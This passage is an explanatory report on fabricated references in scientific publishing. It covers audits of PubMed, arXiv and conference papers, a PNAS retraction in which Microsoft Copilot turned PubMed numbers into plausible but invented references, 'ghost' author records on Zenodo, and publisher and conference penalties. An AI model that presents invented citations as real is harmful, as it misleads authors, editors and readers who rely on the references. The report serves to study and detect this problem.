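Both audits show a steep rise from mid-2024. In the *Lancet* audit, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. News reports introduced errors into these figures. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* gives the total as 4,406 instead of 4,046. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, report that 57 in 10,000 papers were affected by 2026, but 57 is the number of fabricated *references* per 10,000 papers. One affected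 paper in 277 is about 36 in 10,000.

Topaz attributes the delay of about eighteen months between ChatGPT's release and the rise in invented references to publication time, since biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. That accounts for less than half of the delay and doesn't explain why preprints, which appear within days, show the same one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came with newer tools that search the web and add citations automatically.

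Neither audit proves that a language model wrote any particular reference. Paper mills, which sell fake research papers, may account for some of the invented ones. But Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in fields where abstracts showed more signs of model-written text (r = 0.44), and in individual papers with more of those signs.

The *Lancet* audit also found 57% more fabricated references per paper in review articles than in other papers. Reviews have longer reference lists, so they would contain more fabricated ones even if every reference were equally likely to be invented. The difference doesn't by itself show that people who write reviews are more careless.

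### Audits that checked suspects by hand

In smaller audits, people can look up every suspect reference. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covered all 17,842 papers from six computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Software found 2,950 papers with a suspect reference, and the researchers checked each paper's suspect references until they found an invented one or had checked them all. They found invented references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

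Their definition includes some references that resemble a real work but in which at least two details, such as the title and authors, match no reliable source. Some of the 295 may therefore contain badly garbled references to real works. But they considered only references that mentioned arXiv or certain conferences, so they will have missed others.

In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter definition to papers on computing education, counting a reference as invented only if it had demonstrably false details, such as a page range that could not exist. At the field's main conference, they found 3 invented references in 2025 and 17 in 2026. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses what GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, found when it checked papers from the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

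| Papers | Who checked them | Share with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2025 (computational linguistics) | Sakai and colleagues | 3.7% |
| SIGCSE Technical Symposium 2026 (computing education) | Denny and colleagues | 2.3% |
| NeurIPS 2025 (machine learning) | GPTZero | 1.1% |
| PubMed Central, early 2026 | The *Lancet* team | 0.4% |

The differences between rows come from the definitions and the choice of references as well as the fields, so the rise over time within one audit is better evidence than the ranking.

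*Nature* published another analysis in April 2026, produced with the company Grounded AI. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, summarise it as finding that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid AI-generated references. In a post on HN Showcase, Grounded AI's Nick Morley gives a larger estimate of hundreds of thousands of papers. However, he also counts "Frankenstein" citations, which combine parts of real ones, and the company has a commercial interest in the problem. The lower figure is safer to repeat, as long as the "may" is kept.

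### Where screening fails

Most affected papers (91% in the *Lancet* audit) contain only one or two invented references among many real ones. Sakai and colleagues suggest looking more closely at any paper in which software flags three or four references. The table shows what their data imply for different thresholds.

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers to check | Affected papers among them | Share of all affected papers |
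|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 20% |
| 3 or more | 168 | 96 | 33% |
| 2 or more | 694 | 172 | 58% |
| 1 or more | 2,950 | 295 | 100% |

A paper with four flags very probably has a problem, but a conference that checked only those papers would miss four-fifths of the affected ones.

arXiv's moderators screen submissions for basic scholarly standards, not for false references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, several times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got through. Rejected manuscripts probably held only about 5% of all submitted references, so the moderators removed a fifth of the invented ones without looking for them.

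Journals apparently removed an even smaller share of the invented references that reached them. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. The true share could be lower, because some unmatched references are real works that a journal has no reason to remove. The sample also excludes preprints that journals rejected.

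A venue's prestige offers limited protection against invented references. Zhao and colleagues found that biomedical journals in the top tenth by impact had the lowest rates and those in the bottom tenth had the highest, but there was no consistent trend in between. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of the 53 affected NeurIPS papers. Reviewers are likely to notice an invented reference only if they know the literature well enough to realize they have never come across the work, and they have little reason to look up a title that suits the topic.

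Publishers rarely act on invented references after a paper is published. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the *Lancet* audit. Some of those papers were only weeks old, but most were older.

### How PNAS came to retract a commentary

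On 6 July 2026, the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary about immune tissue around the ageing brain, which it had published in September 2025. 李 and 梅 describe what went wrong, based on the retraction notice.

1. The authors had a list of PubMed numbers for the articles they wanted to cite.
2. They asked Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to turn the numbers into formatted references.
3. Copilot returned references that looked normal, and the authors submitted them unchecked.
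4. Of the dozen or so references in the published commentary, most matched nothing in public databases.
5. The editors noticed citations they could not verify, and the authors explained how they had made the list.

PubMed or any reference manager will look up a PubMed number and return the stored record. A language model that doesn't look up the number has only the digits, which don't indicate the title or authors. It can still write a reference that suits the article's topic.

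Most of the entries were false, so checking two or three against PubMed would almost certainly have exposed the problem. Printing the numbers beside the references would also have let software compare each reference with its record.

The commentary also had a figure made with generative AI, which *PNAS* does not allow, so it is unclear whether the journal would have retracted it for the references alone. The case does show that formatting can introduce invented references even when the authors have chosen real articles, as they seem to have done here.

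In other cases, the model had a larger role. In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper by an American secondary school student who had used generative AI to find and understand sources. The journal also reported evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review.

### How invented references spread further

Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found that, in all four of their collections, a growing share of references match such an entry but no real publication. They accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the title, so their own estimate misses invented works that enough authors cite.

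A false record can also link to an actual document. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) reports on a study of names that language models tend to give to imaginary experts, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. The researchers found 1,655 records under such names on Zenodo, a repository where anyone with a free account can upload a document and get a genuine DOI. The records named journals that don't exist, and many carried false dates. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar index documents by these "ghost" authors without verifying them. Such records would pass a check of the title or DOI, so a checker also has to confirm that the journal exists and published the article. The author's name alone doesn't show that a record is false, because real people have these names too.

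Copied misprints suggest that many authors copy references without opening the works, and invented references can spread in the same way. Topaz has said that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references and that some appear in systematic reviews. In the interview with 林, however, Topaz describes later authors citing the papers that *contain* fabricated references, which is a different problem. Topaz gives no number in either account. Sakai and colleagues suggest that some authors pick up false references from Google Scholar or reference managers, but they don't measure how often this happens.

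Both Zhao and colleagues and Topaz warn that future models will learn invented references from published papers. The fear is reasonable, but neither audit tested it. Most invented references probably occur too rarely for a model to memorise, and the 26 models tested on biomedical passages did not repeat the ones already in print. A more immediate risk is that a model with web search will find a false database entry and treat it as confirmation that the reference is real.

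Harm to patients is also a concern, but Topaz told 林 that the team had not followed any patients and could not measure it. A fabricated reference in a systematic review matters most if the review relied on it for a result, and the *Lancet* audit did not separate those references from incidental ones.

### What arXiv, conferences and publishers do now

arXiv has the best-known penalty. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. 404 Media lists invented references and leftover remarks from the model among the examples. A moderator has to verify the evidence first, and authors can appeal, according to TechSpot.

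In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the rule is stricter enforcement of existing policy. Authors can ask for reinstatement after their year's suspension. Some may then submit only work that has passed peer review elsewhere, typically for their next three submissions. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be authors.

arXiv also limited authors to two submissions a month in October 2026, as Gooding (2026) reports. The aim was to relieve moderators after submissions had doubled in two years, according to Gault (2026). It has not yet reduced the total, which reached about 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit does nothing to check references, though it may restrain some of the authors who produce false ones. Zhao and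 colleagues found that authors who cited invented works had published relatively little before 2023 and have since increased their output much faster than comparable authors.

ICLR, a machine learning conference, rejects papers with invented references without review and treats such references as a breach of its code of ethics. ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, did the same during its 2026 review process. When it then checked the final versions of accepted papers, it found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 of them.

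EMNLP 2026 arranged for GPTZero's software to check every reference in every submission, according to the company. Senior members of the programme committee examine whatever it flags. EMNLP can reject a submission for a single unverifiable reference, and may bar all its authors from the conference in 2026 and 2027.

Publishers have mostly been more lenient. In May 2026, Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts with suspect references back to their authors. It usually rejects a manuscript if such references make up more than a small proportion of the list or damage the paper as a whole. PLOS was still exploring ways to screen all its submissions. A spokesperson for the *Science* journals said they already used automatic checks and had found no false references in their published papers. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* also said they had tools to verify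 citations.

### The case for and against penalties

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argued in *The Lancet* that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference. They reasoned that authors are responsible for everything in a paper, and that retractions would encourage others to check their references. arXiv similarly reasons that if authors didn't check what a language model wrote, readers can't trust any of it.

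David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks that retraction should depend on how much the paper's results rely on a false reference. Topaz agrees and considers a correction more proportionate than retraction when one or two incidental references are false. PLOS points out that misconduct requires intent, which institutions have to investigate. Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties because an author may have copied a false reference from a source that seemed reliable.

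The *PNAS* case shows that an invented reference doesn't always mean the authors ignored the literature. But there is evidence that it is often a sign of wider reliance on a model. Zhao and colleagues found that even the real references in affected papers favoured prominent authors more than those in comparable papers did, as one would expect if a model had suggested many of them. An invented reference is therefore a good reason to check the rest of a paper before deciding what to do with it.

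Harsh penalties may also deter little if they are rare. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale. When 98.4% of affected papers draw no response, a routine check with a mild consequence would probably change more authors' habits than a severe but rare penalty.

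Mohammad Hosseini, who studies AI ethics at Northwestern University, calls invented references the "tip of the iceberg" and worries more about citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete. Published error rates support his concern, since invented references make up roughly 0.3% of references in PubMed Central, while human authors made major errors in about 8% of medical quotations even before language models. An author can avoid every penalty described here by looking up each title, without reading any of the works.

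### An editor's order of work

Software is useful for a first check of references but can't settle whether a particular reference is sound. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents, and 33 of those references had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged fewer sound references, 20, but missed 15 of the 33 with problems.

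1. **Ask for identifiers at submission.** Require a DOI or PubMed number for every reference that has one. Have software fetch each record and compare it with what the authors typed.
2. **Check the remaining references before peer review.** Search several databases, and do not accept an entry that exists only because other papers cite it. Topaz considers this early check the most urgent reform, and sees cost and habit as the obstacles, not technology.
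3. **Have a person examine the flags in the authors' own file.** Denny and colleagues looked closely at 828 apparent mismatches and found that 229 came from errors in the publisher's database, while the paper itself was correct.
4. **Ask the authors for the work and for an explanation.** They may have a copy of an obscure report, or, as at *PNAS*, a list of numbers that leads to the right articles.
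5. **If a reference is invented, check whether other cited works support their claims.** Start with those that the conclusions depend on.
6. **Decide about the paper.** Before publication, return it for repair if the false references are few and incidental, and reject it if they are not. After publication, issue a correction or a retraction on the same basis, and name the false references in the notice so that others can recognise them.
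7. **Decide about the authors separately.** Refer the case to their institution if there are signs of intent, such as a repeated pattern or people listed as authors without their knowledge.
8. **Check the final version again.** Topaz became interested in the subject after using a chatbot to polish a commentary. It slipped in a false reference that Topaz missed despite checking the citations, and the journal's editor caught it.
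9. **Look for copies.** Search for other papers that cite the invented work, tell their editors, and report the false entry to the databases that list it.

Cleaning up older papers would mean repeating much of this for millions of articles. Topaz expects it to be the hardest reform to carry out, because it is expensive and no organisation is responsible for it. A journal with limited staff could start with its systematic reviews and clinical guidelines, where a false reference is most likely to affect a decision.
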